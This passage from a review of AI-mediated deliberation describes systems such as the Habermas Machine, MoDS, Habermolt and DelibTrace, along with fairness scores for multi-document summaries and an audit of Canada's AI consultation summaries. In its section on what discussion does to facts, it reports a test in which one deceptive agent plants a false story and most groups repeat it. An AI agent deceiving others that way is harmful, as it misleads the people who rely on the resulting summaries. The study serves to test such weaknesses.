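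The voting part of the method has also spread to *Habermolt*, where the Schulze method combines the rankings of model agents instead of people.

It is less clear how well the Habermas Machine would work for a real decision. Its designers assume that people report their views sincerely, but acknowledge that participants might learn to manipulate the result. An opponent of the closure could exaggerate their opposition, hoping to move the compromise closer to their real view. The designers call for tests in which people try to do this.

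In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) proposes a way for participants to check whether their opinions influenced a statement. The software would remove one person's opinion, rewrite the statement and see which clauses changed. Participants could also challenge any clause that misrepresented them. This resembles the 2022 test with excluded opinions, except that participants would see the results. Language models seldom write the same text twice, so the software would have to produce several versions with and without each opinion to separate a person's influence from chance.

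## Deliberation among model agents

In the Habermas Machine, people write opinions, rank statements and criticize the winning statement. Other systems give some or all of these tasks to model agents. The agents described here each represent a view, whereas those in REFER only had jobs such as counting and editing. In a system called MoDS, each agent represents one document. A "digital representative" speaks for a particular person at one step of a discussion, and an agent on the Habermolt platform speaks for its user in discussions that the user may never see.

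### One agent per document

MoDS answers debatable yes-or-no questions from documents that disagree. Balepur, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *MoDS*, modeled the system on a panel discussion with a moderator. If the 100 answers about the street were long letters, it would work like this:

1. Software retrieves the three passages in each letter that are most relevant to the question. A model reads these extracts and chooses topics, such as noise and access.
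2. For each topic, a moderator (also a model) picks the letters with something to say about it and writes a separate question for each. A caregiver's letter might get "Where do you park when you visit?"
3. Each letter's agent uses its question to find three passages in the letter, then reports the facts in them as support for "yes" or "no".
4. The software files these facts in an outline under the topic, with the letter's number.
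5. A model writes the summary from the outline, one paragraph per topic, and cites the letters.

The agents never communicate with one another, so the process is closer to a series of interviews than to a panel. The tailored questions help find letters that make an unusual point. For example, a search for "access" might miss a letter that only mentions a taxi with a ramp, but a question about taxis would find it.

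Balepur and colleagues tested MoDS with GPT-4 on 473 collections of about ten web pages each. They measured coverage as the share of documents that the summary cites at least once. For balance, they took the share p(s) of cited documents on each side s and calculated its distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) from a target share q(s):

distance = Σₛ p(s) ln(p(s) / q(s))

The table gives their results for three-topic summaries on one of the two datasets, which they built from a debating website. The target here is an even split, so 0 means perfect balance.

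| Method | Coverage, whole summary | Coverage, average paragraph | Distance, whole summary | Distance, average paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoDS | 87% | 61% | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Summarize each document, then merge | 79% | 36% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Update a draft document by document | 62% | 47% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| All documents in one prompt | 59% | 28% | 0.21 | 0.43 |

MoDS has its largest advantage within paragraphs, where it cited on average 38% more of the documents than the next-best method. Its lead over merging is modest for whole summaries. The 76 people who rated a sample of the summaries also found those from MoDS the most balanced, though on one dataset its score was only slightly higher than merging's (4.04 against 3.94 out of 5). They found its summaries about as readable as the others.

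Citations are a rough measure of coverage, because a document counts in full however little of it the summary uses. The four-word sentence "Opponents worry about access [3, 8, 14, 21]" counts as covering four letters. The even split is also the wrong target for most consultations. Of the 85 residents who are simply for or against closing the street, 71% are for it. A summary that cited all 85 would have a distance of 0.09, while one that cited 25 from each side would have a perfect score of 0. Balepur and colleagues also report the distance from the actual mix of documents, and on that measure the summary citing all 85 would score 0. They consider the even split more important, which makes sense for web pages, since the number of pages on each side is a poor guide to public support.

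### Agents that stand in for people

A digital representative has a harder job, because it has to supply something that its person hasn't written. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that it doesn't need to copy the person's words. It needs to lead the group to an outcome that is just as good for that person. In simplified form, if ω is the outcome when people take part, ω′ the outcome when representatives take part, and gᵢ how much person i agrees with an outcome, the representative's error is:

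errorᵢ = | E[gᵢ(ω′)] − E[gᵢ(ω)] |

E stands for the average over many runs. The full definition uses the largest error across a range of decision procedures, so a representative can't pass by doing well under only one of them.

The experiment used data from the Habermas Machine study, in which 2,290 people in Britain had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. The researchers kept everyone's opinions and replaced only their critiques of the draft statement. They trained two versions of Chinchilla, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to predict each person's actual critique, so the training didn't directly aim for equal outcomes. The models predicted critiques best when they could also read what the person had written about other questions. Demographic details alone were much less useful.

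When trained models replaced participants and wrote critiques for them, the group's final statement was about as acceptable to those participants as the original one, even when models replaced the whole group. Untrained models did clearly worse. However, these results rely on another model's estimates of how acceptable the statements were, because the participants were not asked.

A bad representative can also lead to the same outcome as a good one. The researchers noticed that the Habermas Machine tends to disregard critiques that differ from those of the rest of the group. In one example, a participant supported a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model repeated the warning, while the smaller one wrote only that it agreed and that the draft captured the nuances. If the machine would have disregarded the warning, both critiques would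 lead to the same statement, and the test would rate the two representatives as equally good. Similarly, if the only person opposed to closing the street had a representative that endorsed the closure, the test might not detect the error.

Jarrett and colleagues intend such agents for testing procedures before people use them, and they warn against replacing people in real decisions. They also used old models, as they first presented the work at a workshop in 2023, according to the reference list of *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025).

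### Habermolt: agents that join while their users are away

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. By May 2026 it had hosted 140 discussions, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. A user chats with an agent, which saves what it learns about the user's values in a text document called its memory. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that its memory contains enough information about the user. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences on the user's behalf and ranks the consensus statements agents have proposed. If it thinks an important position is missing, it can propose another statement. The Schulze method then combines the agents' rankings to select the winning statement.

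Users can also send their agent to a particular discussion, and the agent first interviews them about the topic. Some users connect an agent they run themselves.

The discussions have no rounds. When an agent proposes a new statement, the platform puts it in the middle of every other agent's ranking and recalculates the winner. Agents can move the statement up or down the next time they check the discussion. Until then, the result depends partly on positions that the platform assigned.

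*Habermolt* reports how similar the opinions in a discussion were to one another, measured by cosine similarity:

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, without asking the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| By an agent that the user runs elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from memory began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". The most likely reason is that an agent fills gaps in its memory with the model's usual answer. For example, an agent that knows its user cares about the environment would probably support closing a street to cars, without knowing that the user's mother depends on a caregiver who comes by car. Opinions from agents with longer memories were no more varied and, if anything, were slightly more alike (a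 correlation of 0.15).

Some of the similarity may come from the instructions. The platform's own agents have to state the position in the first sentence and the strongest reason in the second, without hedging, and opinions written to one template will have similar embeddings. An agent that finds no clear position in its memory is supposed to say so in a fixed sentence, which would also make the opinions more alike. The figure for interviews is also based on only 33 opinions, from people who cared enough about a topic to answer questions on it. The difference is plausible, but it needs to be tested by having the same users' agents write both kinds of opinion.

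Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the action that a model judge considers most likely to misrepresent them. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents run on the platform have ever revised an opinion. Most of the others probably never checked what their agent wrote, though it's possible they were satisfied with it. Users who complained usually wanted to tone down a claim, such as by changing "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" in a description of AI, or to add a second side to their view. One user couldn't understand the opinion their agent had submitted for them. Another objected to an argument, got a rewrite that conceded the point but kept the conclusion, and gave up. These cases can't be used to estimate an error rate, because about half of them followed an email that pointed users to the opinions judged most likely to misrepresent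 them.

A correction changes the agent's memory and therefore its future opinions, but not the opinions it has already submitted in other discussions. If an agent has made the same mistake in 20 discussions and its user corrects it in one, the user has to find and fix the other 19 by hand.

### What a discussion does to facts

The agents in MoDS and Habermolt don't argue with one another. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens to information when agents do. Its test, DelibTrace, uses 710 Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong and 1,044 news stories, each paired with a yes-or-no question. GPT-5 breaks each text into "atomic" facts, which are short statements that make sense on their own. It marks a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone answers the question. A typical text has 12 to 16 facts, about eight of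 them critical.

GPT-5 then divides the facts into four overlapping sets. Each agent gets one set and a starting position, yes or no, and writes a post that is supposed to mention all its facts. In each of three rounds, the agent reads other agents' posts and rewrites its own as a single paragraph, under instructions to keep its facts as far as possible. Wan and colleagues tried three communication patterns. In the full pattern, every agent reads every other agent's post. In the tree, an agent exchanges posts with one agent above it and up to two below. In the chain, it exchanges posts only with its immediate neighbors.

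To measure retention, they use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of facts that two sets share by the number that appear in either:

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

If agent i starts with the set of facts Bᵢ and its post after round j contains the set B̂ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾, retention for the whole group and for the average of N agents is:

group retention = J(∪ᵢ Bᵢ, ∪ᵢ B̂ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾)

agent retention = (1/N) Σᵢ J(Bᵢ, B̂ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾)

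Suppose agents discussing the street start with ten facts between them, and seven of the ten appear somewhere in their last posts. Group retention is then 0.7. The agents' positions get a separate score, entropy, in which p(s) is the share of agents who take position s:

H = −Σₛ p(s) log p(s)

With logarithms to base 2, an even split scores 1, a 75–25 split scores 0.81 and unanimity scores 0.

This is how much of the critical information had disappeared from the whole group's posts after three rounds:

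| Model and texts | Full | Tree | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Reddit posts | 53.5% | 64.7% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4.1, news | 67.8% | 72.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Reddit posts | 23.3% | 22.6% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, news | 35.1% | 38.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, Reddit posts | 21.7% | 22.8% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, news | 28.3% | 29.6% | 28.9% |

Wan and colleagues emphasize losses of just over 72%, but these come from one model. The other two models lost between 20% and 40%, which would still be serious in a consultation.

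Wan and colleagues report higher losses for individual agents, from 60% to 85%, but the loss they measure also rises when an agent learns new facts. An agent that starts with four facts about the street, keeps them all and learns four more from its neighbors has a retention of 0.5, as if it had lost half of what it knew. This is because the two sets share four facts out of eight. Learning from others is one of the purposes of a discussion, so the group figures are safer to rely on.

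GPT-4.1's agents moved steadily toward agreement. With all three models, the group's final majority usually matched the answer that the same model gives when asked directly (59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and pattern). Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that agents drift toward the model's own opinion. But the model had read the whole text before it answered directly, so a group that pooled its facts well could reach the same answer.

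### How much of the loss is real?

DelibTrace counts a fact as lost if no agent repeats it in the last round. People at the end of a meeting don't repeat every point either, but they can still remember them. The agents' prompt for each round contains only the latest posts, so once a fact is missing from all of them, the agents can no longer use it, although anyone who kept the transcript could still look it up.

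Writing a single paragraph also forces agents to leave things out. To separate this from the effect of discussion, Wan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 agents rewrite their posts three times without reading anyone else's. On news, the group lost 19 percentage points of its critical facts, compared with 68 in a full discussion. So most of the loss comes from the discussion, perhaps partly because an agent that answers several others in one paragraph has less room for its own facts. GPT-4.1 also tends to write briefly, averaging 87 words when describing 100 news articles, while Qwen averaged 133 and Gemini 146.

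The "critical" label is less certain. Three annotators picked the fact in each pair that mattered more to the question. They matched GPT-5's labels 77% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and their agreement score with each other was only 0.54. The main result doesn't depend on these labels, though, because the groups lost an even larger share of all facts than of critical ones.

The harm from these losses is harder to measure. GPT-5 judged that the facts left after three rounds would seriously mislead a reader for 65% of the Reddit posts and 58% of the news stories, but nobody checked this with human readers. In another test, on Reddit posts with a clear right answer, the groups got about 19% wrong. Wan and colleagues had chosen posts that a single model answered correctly, so the groups could only match it or do worse.

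In a more worrying test, one dishonest agent entered discussions of the news with a false story, which GPT-4.1 could always identify as false when it had the full article. The other agents had the true facts between them, yet 59% of the groups' final outputs contained the false claim. A summary from such a discussion could repeat a lobby group's false claim about the street even though the residents' letters disproved it.

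### Do the agents persuade one another?

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, ran debates with six models, including two versions of GPT-6. In each debate, six agents playing Korean citizens, three on each side, discussed a policy question for three rounds. With the main model, between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides. The researchers then repeated the debates with each agent seeing only its own earlier contributions. In five of the six models, the groups ended up with almost the same split, on average, as in the original debates. Much of the apparent persuasion therefore occurred without any exchange between agents.

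The models also poorly matched the result of a real deliberation. In 2017 a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Among those who took a side, support for finishing them was 59.3% before a three-day session and 59.2% after it. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents for each model from respondents' survey records, using their age, sex, province, occupation and party. After the debates, support among the agents was between 31% and 49%, so a majority of agents in all six models took the side that lost in the real panel. The agents read short summaries and had no experts to question, so the comparison is inexact. But support among agents kept out of the debates was within nine points of support among those that debated, which again suggests that discussion had little effect on the result.

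Agents were also less likely to accept an argument from another participant than the same argument with no source. When the researchers presented it as something the agent had said earlier, 81% to 93% of agents switched to it.

Wan and colleagues found that discussion removed many facts from GPT-4.1's posts, while Jang and colleagues found that it had little effect on where groups ended up with most of the models they tested. Nobody has run both tests on the same models, but if both results hold, a town loses information when agents discuss an issue and gets little benefit from the discussion.

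Jang and colleagues did find that agents gave nearly twice as many distinct reasons by the end of a debate, often for both sides. That doesn't contradict the loss of facts, because the new reasons can come from the model. The researchers suggest using such debates to bring up arguments for people to consider, which seems sensible before a consultation. Once residents have responded, a model's plausible argument about bus routes can't replace what a resident wrote about a wheelchair ramp.

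### Groups of models and groups of people

DelibSim, a test introduced in *Can LLMs deliberate?*, compares groups of five agents with real citizens' assemblies on 12 topics. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the fuller account. The agents speak in random order for two rounds and can read everything said so far. Before and after, they complete the same survey as the people did, in which they rate arguments and rank policies. If xᵢ is the list of standardized answers from participant i, the diversity of a group of n is the average distance between two of its members:

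D = [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ_{i<j} ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

The experiment had 1,980 runs with 11 setups of recent models, although 660 of those runs skipped the discussion and only repeated the survey. The agents' discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 for justification, respect and similar qualities, close to the 2.98 of a human deliberative poll. Their diversity was far lower:

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
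|---|---|---|
| People | 18.78 | 17.57 |
| Agents told only to deliberate | 6.56 | 6.93 |
| Agents told how to deliberate well | 6.51 | 6.77 |

The agents started with similar answers and moved slightly apart, unlike people, who started far apart and moved closer together. The agents' initial similarity is unsurprising because they weren't representing anyone. In most groups they were five copies of one model with the same instructions, set to give the most predictable answer. The result is a reason for caution about asking five agents instead of five residents, but it provides little evidence about agents given residents' letters. The agents also saw their earlier answers when they retook the survey, which probably discouraged change.

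DelibSim also measures whether members who agree about the arguments agree about the policies to the same degree. For each pair, it takes the correlation between their ratings of the arguments, ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ), and between their rankings of the policies, ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ), then averages the differences over all pairs:

index = 1 − 2 × average of |ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|

Two residents who disagree about closing the street score well if they disagree about access to the same extent, so a high score doesn't require consensus. In the human assemblies, the index rose by about 0.10. Among agents with detailed instructions, it rose by about 0.03, and on some ethical topics, such as a policy on begging, it fell.

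Groups that mixed models from different companies had a diversity of about 9.5, still half the human level. In a smaller trial of 60 discussions, Flechtner sorted real participants' answers into five clusters per topic and gave each agent one cluster's views. Diversity rose to 27.7, above the human level, but the index didn't improve. One reason diversity was so high is that every cluster got one agent, whatever its size. On energy policy, the clusters contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, so one of the five agents represented a view held by only one person in 29. A town that built agents this way would hear rare opinions but couldn't tell from the discussion how rare they were.

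### Designs that lose less

The best-tested remedy is to question the sources separately, with one agent per document. When Balepur and colleagues instead gave a single model the extracts from all the documents, the share of documents in each topic of the outline fell from 79% to 47% on one dataset and from 78% to 46% on the other.

Keeping a structured record helps too. In a version of MoDS where every agent answered on every topic, the summary cited 96% of the documents in one dataset when the software kept an outline, but 88% when it updated ordinary paragraphs. Coverage within the summary's paragraphs also fell, from 75% to 60%. Wan and colleagues propose a similar record for discussions, a shared list of evidence that agents can consult in every round, but they haven't tested it. It would address the weakness in their setup, where a fact disappears once no agent repeats it.

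In the same version of MoDS, where every agent answered, the summary cited 96% of the documents, compared with 90% when the moderator chose which agents to hear. But each selected agent contributed more facts, and the system needed fewer calls to the model. A company summarizing web pages might accept the lower coverage, but a government that has promised to consider every response should probably let every agent answer.

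Shorter discussions lose fewer critical facts. In full discussions of the news, GPT-4.1 retained 66% of these facts after one round and 32% after three, while Qwen retained 92% and 72%. The communication pattern matters much less than the number of rounds. Letting every agent read all the messages helped GPT-4.1 but made almost no difference to the other two models.

A group made up of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen kept 60% of the critical facts in the news, less than Gemini alone (65%) or Qwen alone (72%). Wan and colleagues contrast the group with a mix of three GPT models, which kept 36%, but a town would have done better to pick the single model that keeps the most.

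Instructions can help agents hold their positions without helping them retain facts. When Wan and colleagues told agents to be stubborn, the groups stayed much more divided but lost about as many facts as before. Jang and colleagues found that a one-line reminder of their starting position made agents much less likely to switch sides. Such a reminder could keep an agent representing an opponent of the street closure from drifting into support for it, though the agent might still fail to mention the taxis.

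For agents that speak for absent people, the only change supported by some evidence is to interview the person about the question itself. Such an interview takes up the time the agent was meant to save, which may be why only 33 of the opinions that Habermolt compared came from one.

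## Scores that compare how well each group is covered

A town can check its summary, however it was produced, by sorting the answers into labeled groups and comparing how much of the summary each group gets. In the street example, the labels would be the three positions. Researchers mostly use labels that come with their data, such as the star ratings of reviews or the names of speakers in a debate.

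### Shares of the text

*Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* introduced two unfairness rates, along with a benchmark of six datasets called PerspectiveSumm. Let p(k) be group k's share of the words in the source, q(k) its share of the summary, and K the number of groups. A summary is unfair if at least one group gets less than 80% of its due:

q(k) < 0.8 × p(k)

The Binary Unfair Rate is the percentage of summaries that fail this test. The Unfair Error Rate is the average shortfall, and it ignores any surplus:

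UER = (1/K) Σₖ max(0, p(k) − q(k))

Counting words in the source favors people who write long letters. If supporters of the street closure wrote 10 words each, people who want a trial wrote 20 and opponents wrote 40, the target for the 25 opponents would be 53% of the summary. A town could instead use each position's share of residents as the target.

The harder part is finding q(k), because a model writes new sentences that belong to no group in particular. The simplest method is word overlap, which credits each word of the summary to every group that used it. A word like "street" then counts for all three positions and hides differences between them. The alternative is to compare the meaning of the summary with the meaning of each group's combined text, using one of two standard similarity scores, BERTScore or BARTScore. A formula called softmax turns the similarities s into shares:

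q(k) = exp(sₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

The researchers set T to 0.1 because this came closest to people's own counts. The shares depend heavily on T. If two groups have similarities of 0.60 and 0.55, their shares are 62% and 38% with T = 0.1, but 51% and 49% with T = 1.

The share of summaries counted as unfair also depends on the method. Among GPT-3.5's summaries of Yelp reviews, 21% were unfair by word overlap, 36% by BERTScore and 64% by BARTScore. Summaries written by people did worse than GPT-3.5's by word overlap and BERTScore, but slightly better by BARTScore.

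The researchers tested nine models, all from 2023 or earlier. Averaged over the three methods, GPT-4's summaries were unfair 39% of the time for Yelp reviews, 75% for Amazon reviews and 97% for US Supreme Court hearings. These figures reflect the number of groups as much as the model. Yelp reviews had three labels, Amazon reviews had five, and the hearings had up to ten speakers, and with more groups, it is more likely that at least one will get too little coverage. When Claude Instant summarized whole hearings and debates, at least 99% of its summaries were unfair, but the average shortfall was only about two percentage points.

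### Allowing for repetition

If 60 people make the same complaint, one sentence can speak for all of them, but a score based on shares of the text demands that the summary keep going. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* offers Equal Coverage as a replacement. The calculation has four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the summary into simple facts, and software removes near-duplicates.
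2. The software cuts each source document into chunks of up to 100 words.
3. An entailment model, which estimates the probability that one text implies another, compares every chunk with every fact.
4. For each fact, the document keeps the score of its best chunk.

Call that score e(d, s) for document d and fact s. If the summary has m facts, the document's coverage is its average score:

c(d) = (1/m) Σₛ e(d, s)

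Let Cₖ be the average coverage of the documents in group k, and C the average over all documents. Then:

Equal Coverage = (1/K) Σₖ |Cₖ − C|

A score of 0 means that the summary covers every group equally, and higher scores are worse.

Two summaries from the start of the street example show the difference. One gives each position space in proportion to its support, and the other is more detailed and covers the groups equally well. Suppose every supporter mentions noise and half also mention evenings outdoors. Ten opponents write about parking, eight about taxis and seven about caregivers. All 15 people in the last group want a trial, and three of them want the results published. Suppose also that the entailment model gives each opponent's letter a score of 0.6 for the vague claim that disabled people could not get home.

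| Fact in the summary | Supporters | Opponents | Trial first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proportional summary** | | | |
| Traffic makes the street noisy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| People could sit outside in the evening | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Disabled people could not reach their homes | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| There should be a trial first | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average coverage | 0.375 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| **Detailed summary** | | | |
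| Closure would bring relief from noise | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Disabled residents need parking by the door | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Adapted taxis need room | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Caregivers need access | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| There should be a trial first | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The town should publish the results | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average coverage | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.2 |

Over all 100 residents, the proportional summary has an average coverage of 0.30. Its three groups differ from that by 0.075, 0.15 and 0.05, so its Equal Coverage score is 0.092. The same calculation gives the detailed summary 0.013. The two methods therefore disagree about both texts:

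| | Proportional summary | Detailed summary |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of the text | 60%, 25%, 15% | 19%, 53%, 28% |
| Unfair Error Rate | 0 | 0.14 |
| 80% test | Passes | Fails |
| Equal Coverage | 0.092 | 0.013 |

The supporters repeat one another, so a single sentence about noise covers all 60. The opponents make three separate points, and no specific sentence covers more than ten opponents, so a summary needs three sentences to cover them as well as it covers the supporters.

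The researchers asked people to judge 25 summaries of Amazon reviews for which Equal Coverage and a score based on shares disagreed. People sided with Equal Coverage 17 times. However, the annotators worked from a list of the reviews' opinions with repeats removed, which probably biased them toward the score that ignores repetition.

### What a good coverage score can hide

Equal Coverage measures how much of the summary a letter supports, not how much of the letter the summary includes. A summary could therefore leave out all the detail and still score a perfect 0. For example, one that says only that some want closure, some object because of access and some want a trial would get this score, since each group supports one of its three facts.

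Averaging within groups hides omissions too. Suppose the detailed summary dropped taxis and caregivers and added two more points about parking that all ten parking letters contain. The opponents' coverage would rise from 0.167 to 0.2, although 15 of the 25 opponents would have nothing in the summary. The Equal Coverage score would be 0.018, still close to perfect. Measuring each person's coverage separately avoids this problem. An audit of Canada's AI consultation does this with embeddings.

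A summary that covers every group poorly can also score as fair. Summaries the researchers built from random source sentences scored at least as well as every language model on all five datasets. On news articles labeled by stance, the random sentences scored 0.018 and the best model 0.112, where lower is fairer. This is probably because hardly any other document supports a sentence copied from one document, so every group's coverage is close to zero and the gaps between groups are tiny. Dividing the gaps by the average coverage would partly fix this.

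A coverage score also doesn't establish that a summary credits views to the right people. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the general problem with an invented debate. Swapping two speakers' opinions in a summary lowers its BERTScore only from 0.79 to 0.72. With their method, which compares the summary with the source speaker by speaker, the score falls from 0.77 to 0.50. This catches the error much better, but the method also gives a legitimate paraphrase only 0.56.

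### Fair on average

A town that uses the same software for every consultation may also want to know whether it keeps favoring one side. Coverage Parity tests this over a whole corpus. For each document, it subtracts the average coverage C in that consultation from the document's own coverage c(d). If Eₖ is the average of these differences over all documents with label k, then:

Coverage Parity = (1/K) Σₖ |Eₖ|

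Suppose a second street gets the same mix of answers, but its summary errs in the opposite direction. The three groups were at +0.075, −0.15 and −0.05 relative to the average on the first street, and they are at −0.075, +0.15 and +0.05 on the second. These differences cancel out, so Coverage Parity for the two streets is 0, which is perfect, even though each summary has an Equal Coverage score of 0.092. The first summary still under-covers opponents, even though the second over-covers them.

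In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) trained three small models to do better on both scores. For each set of documents, they generated one summary from the full set, one after removing some documents from the best-covered group, and one after removing some from the worst-covered group. They then trained each model to favor the summary with the best Equal Coverage score over the one with the worst, giving more weight to examples that corrected the model's usual bias.

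| Model | Equal Coverage (×100) | Coverage Parity (×100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.14 → 4.53 | 1.30 → 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.12 → 4.04 | 1.57 → 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.11 → 4.15 | 1.35 → 0.46 |

The training reduced bias across the corpus by 62% to 73%, but it reduced the unevenness of the typical summary by only 12% to 21%. It mostly removed a consistent lean toward certain groups, and individual summaries still favored one group or another. In 30 comparisons with models trained on the same score with a standard method, people judged the new method's summary fairer in 18 and the other's in 9.

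Simply asking for fairness also improved both scores, but a model judge rated the resulting summaries worse, especially with Gemma. The trained models' summaries were about as good as before.

### Results for thirteen models

The original study of the two scores tested thirteen models from 2023 and 2024 on reviews, tweets and news. Gemma 2 27B had the best overall result for Equal Coverage, and Llama 2 70B had the best for Coverage Parity. Claude 3 Sonnet, described in the abstract as the fairest, came third on one score and second on the other, so that description makes sense only if the two results are combined. These models are now old, so the patterns in the results are more useful than the ranking.

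All thirteen models favored negative reviews over positive ones. This counts against the suspicion from the *REFER* results that models soften criticism, although the two studies used different scores and mostly different models. All thirteen also favored tweets that supported the topic under discussion and news articles that opposed it. A model's lean in one kind of text therefore doesn't reliably predict its lean in another, so a town would have to test its software on consultation responses.

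The lean also depends on the mix of opinions. With Amazon reviews, almost all the models gave extra coverage to whichever sentiment was in the majority. A mostly positive set of reviews could make a model that favors the majority look biased toward praise. The researchers balanced their samples to prevent this, which a town can't do with the responses it receives.

Another weakness is that the rankings can depend on the choice of entailment model. The researchers recalculated the scores with two other entailment models. For Amazon reviews, the rankings were similar, with correlations of at least 0.73. For political tweets, the original Coverage Parity ranking barely correlated with the other two (−0.13 and 0.01). The scores on those tweets were all so close to zero that the ranking was probably noise.

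### Long letters have more chances

Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, applied both scores to AI search engines, treating each cited web page as a source the answer should cover. In Google's AI Overviews, coverage of social media and forum pages was 22 percentage points below average, and coverage of pages with a negative tone was 14 points below. Coverage of pages under 200 words was 18 points below average.

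Much of the disadvantage for short pages comes from how the score is calculated. Each document is scored by its best chunk, so a long document has more chances to match. If each chunk had a 5% chance of matching a fact by accident, a one-chunk letter would match 5% of the time and a ten-chunk letter 40%. When the researchers averaged the chunks instead, in a smaller sample, the gap for short pages in AI Overviews shrank from 22 points to 1. Forum posts are often short, so the scoring method may also explain part of their low coverage.

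Averaging isn't clearly better, because a long letter would then lose credit for a point it makes only once. For a consultation, it is probably safest to calculate the score with and without averaging and distrust any gap that appears in only one version. Otherwise, a trade association's ten-page submission could seem better covered than residents' one-line comments just because it is longer.

### Choosing the labels and the target

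Group labels are a proxy for views, and sometimes a poor one. A summary can cover men and women equally and still omit what people said about disabled access. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) labels news articles as left, center or right by publisher, so an article whose politics differ from its publisher's still gets the publisher's label.

These scores also don't show what causes a gap between groups. The model may react to who is speaking, or the groups may write different things. *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (Kim, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by changing only the name and occupation attached to 182 comments on US regulations. Eight models produced over 106,000 summaries. When a comment came from a "street vendor" instead of a "financial analyst", the summary was about 1% less similar to the original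 and its language was 0.7 school grades simpler. Gender made no difference, and the effects of race were inconsistent. The models summarized one comment at a time, so a label might matter more when one summary has to cover many comments. Still, an effect this small suggests that a large gap in coverage would mostly come from what people wrote or from the score itself.

*Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) includes a method that can be used to look for imbalance when no labels exist. It uses embeddings to estimate which statements in a summary each contributor would approve, then applies rules from voting theory to find contributors with less than their share of representation. In a test on a ten-statement summary, the results mostly agreed with topic labels that the researchers had assigned by hand and that the method did not use.

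Even if every label is correct, someone still has to decide how much of the summary each group should get. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) points out that measures of diversity and coverage can't settle this, and that giving groups equal shares is different from giving people equal weight. If each position about the street got a third of the text, each person who wants a trial would get four times as much space as each supporter. *When Bigger Isn't Better* reports separate scores for equal and proportional treatment, and no family of models did well on all five of its measures.

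Equal Coverage also has a built-in target, because every group counts the same in its average, whether it has 60 members or one. The detailed summary scores well, but the council can't learn from it that most residents want the street closed. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* points out that modern summaries can convey numbers with words such as "most" and "a few". But the score can't check those words, because no single letter implies that most residents agree with it.

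## An audit of Canada's official consultation summaries

In October 2025, Canada's government gave the public 30 days to comment on a new national AI strategy. The innovation ministry (ISED) asked 26 questions under eight headings, such as education, infrastructure and security. More than 11,300 participants sent about 64,600 answers, making this the largest consultation in the ministry's history. ISED published a summary on February 2, 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026). It also put the original answers online.

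Outsiders could therefore compare the summaries with what people wrote. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) did this by scoring how well the summaries covered each participant. The April 2026 version found that the official summaries covered participants worse than the words of six random participants would have. In a later version, the summaries scored higher than random text of exactly the same length. Both versions found that the summaries covered critics of educational technology and people who distrust both technology and its oversight especially poorly.

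### How the ministry produced its report

ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026) briefly describes the process. Survey software first analyzed the answers for sentiment, keywords and topics. ISED then built a pipeline with four language models: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The pipeline cleaned the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes, and people reviewed the output at several stages. Outside researchers suggested a way to improve the search for meaningful minority opinions.

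ISED used the pipeline's output in its report, partly paraphrased and partly word for word, but readers can't tell which passages came from a model. The ministry calls the result "thorough, unbiased reporting" and estimates that the pipeline saved months.

The only accuracy figure is a success rate of at least 90% in sorting answers into categories. At exactly 90%, about 6,500 answers would be in the wrong category. ISED doesn't explain how it measured success. Even a correctly sorted answer could easily go unmentioned, because the summaries are very short. The education summary has six sentences and about 100 words, while Mahajan analyzed 2,496 responses on that topic.

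### What critics said about the report

ISED's report uses words like "many" and "strongly" but doesn't give the number of people who held each view. After the topic summaries, it does describe people as divided between optimism about AI's potential and skepticism about its risks.

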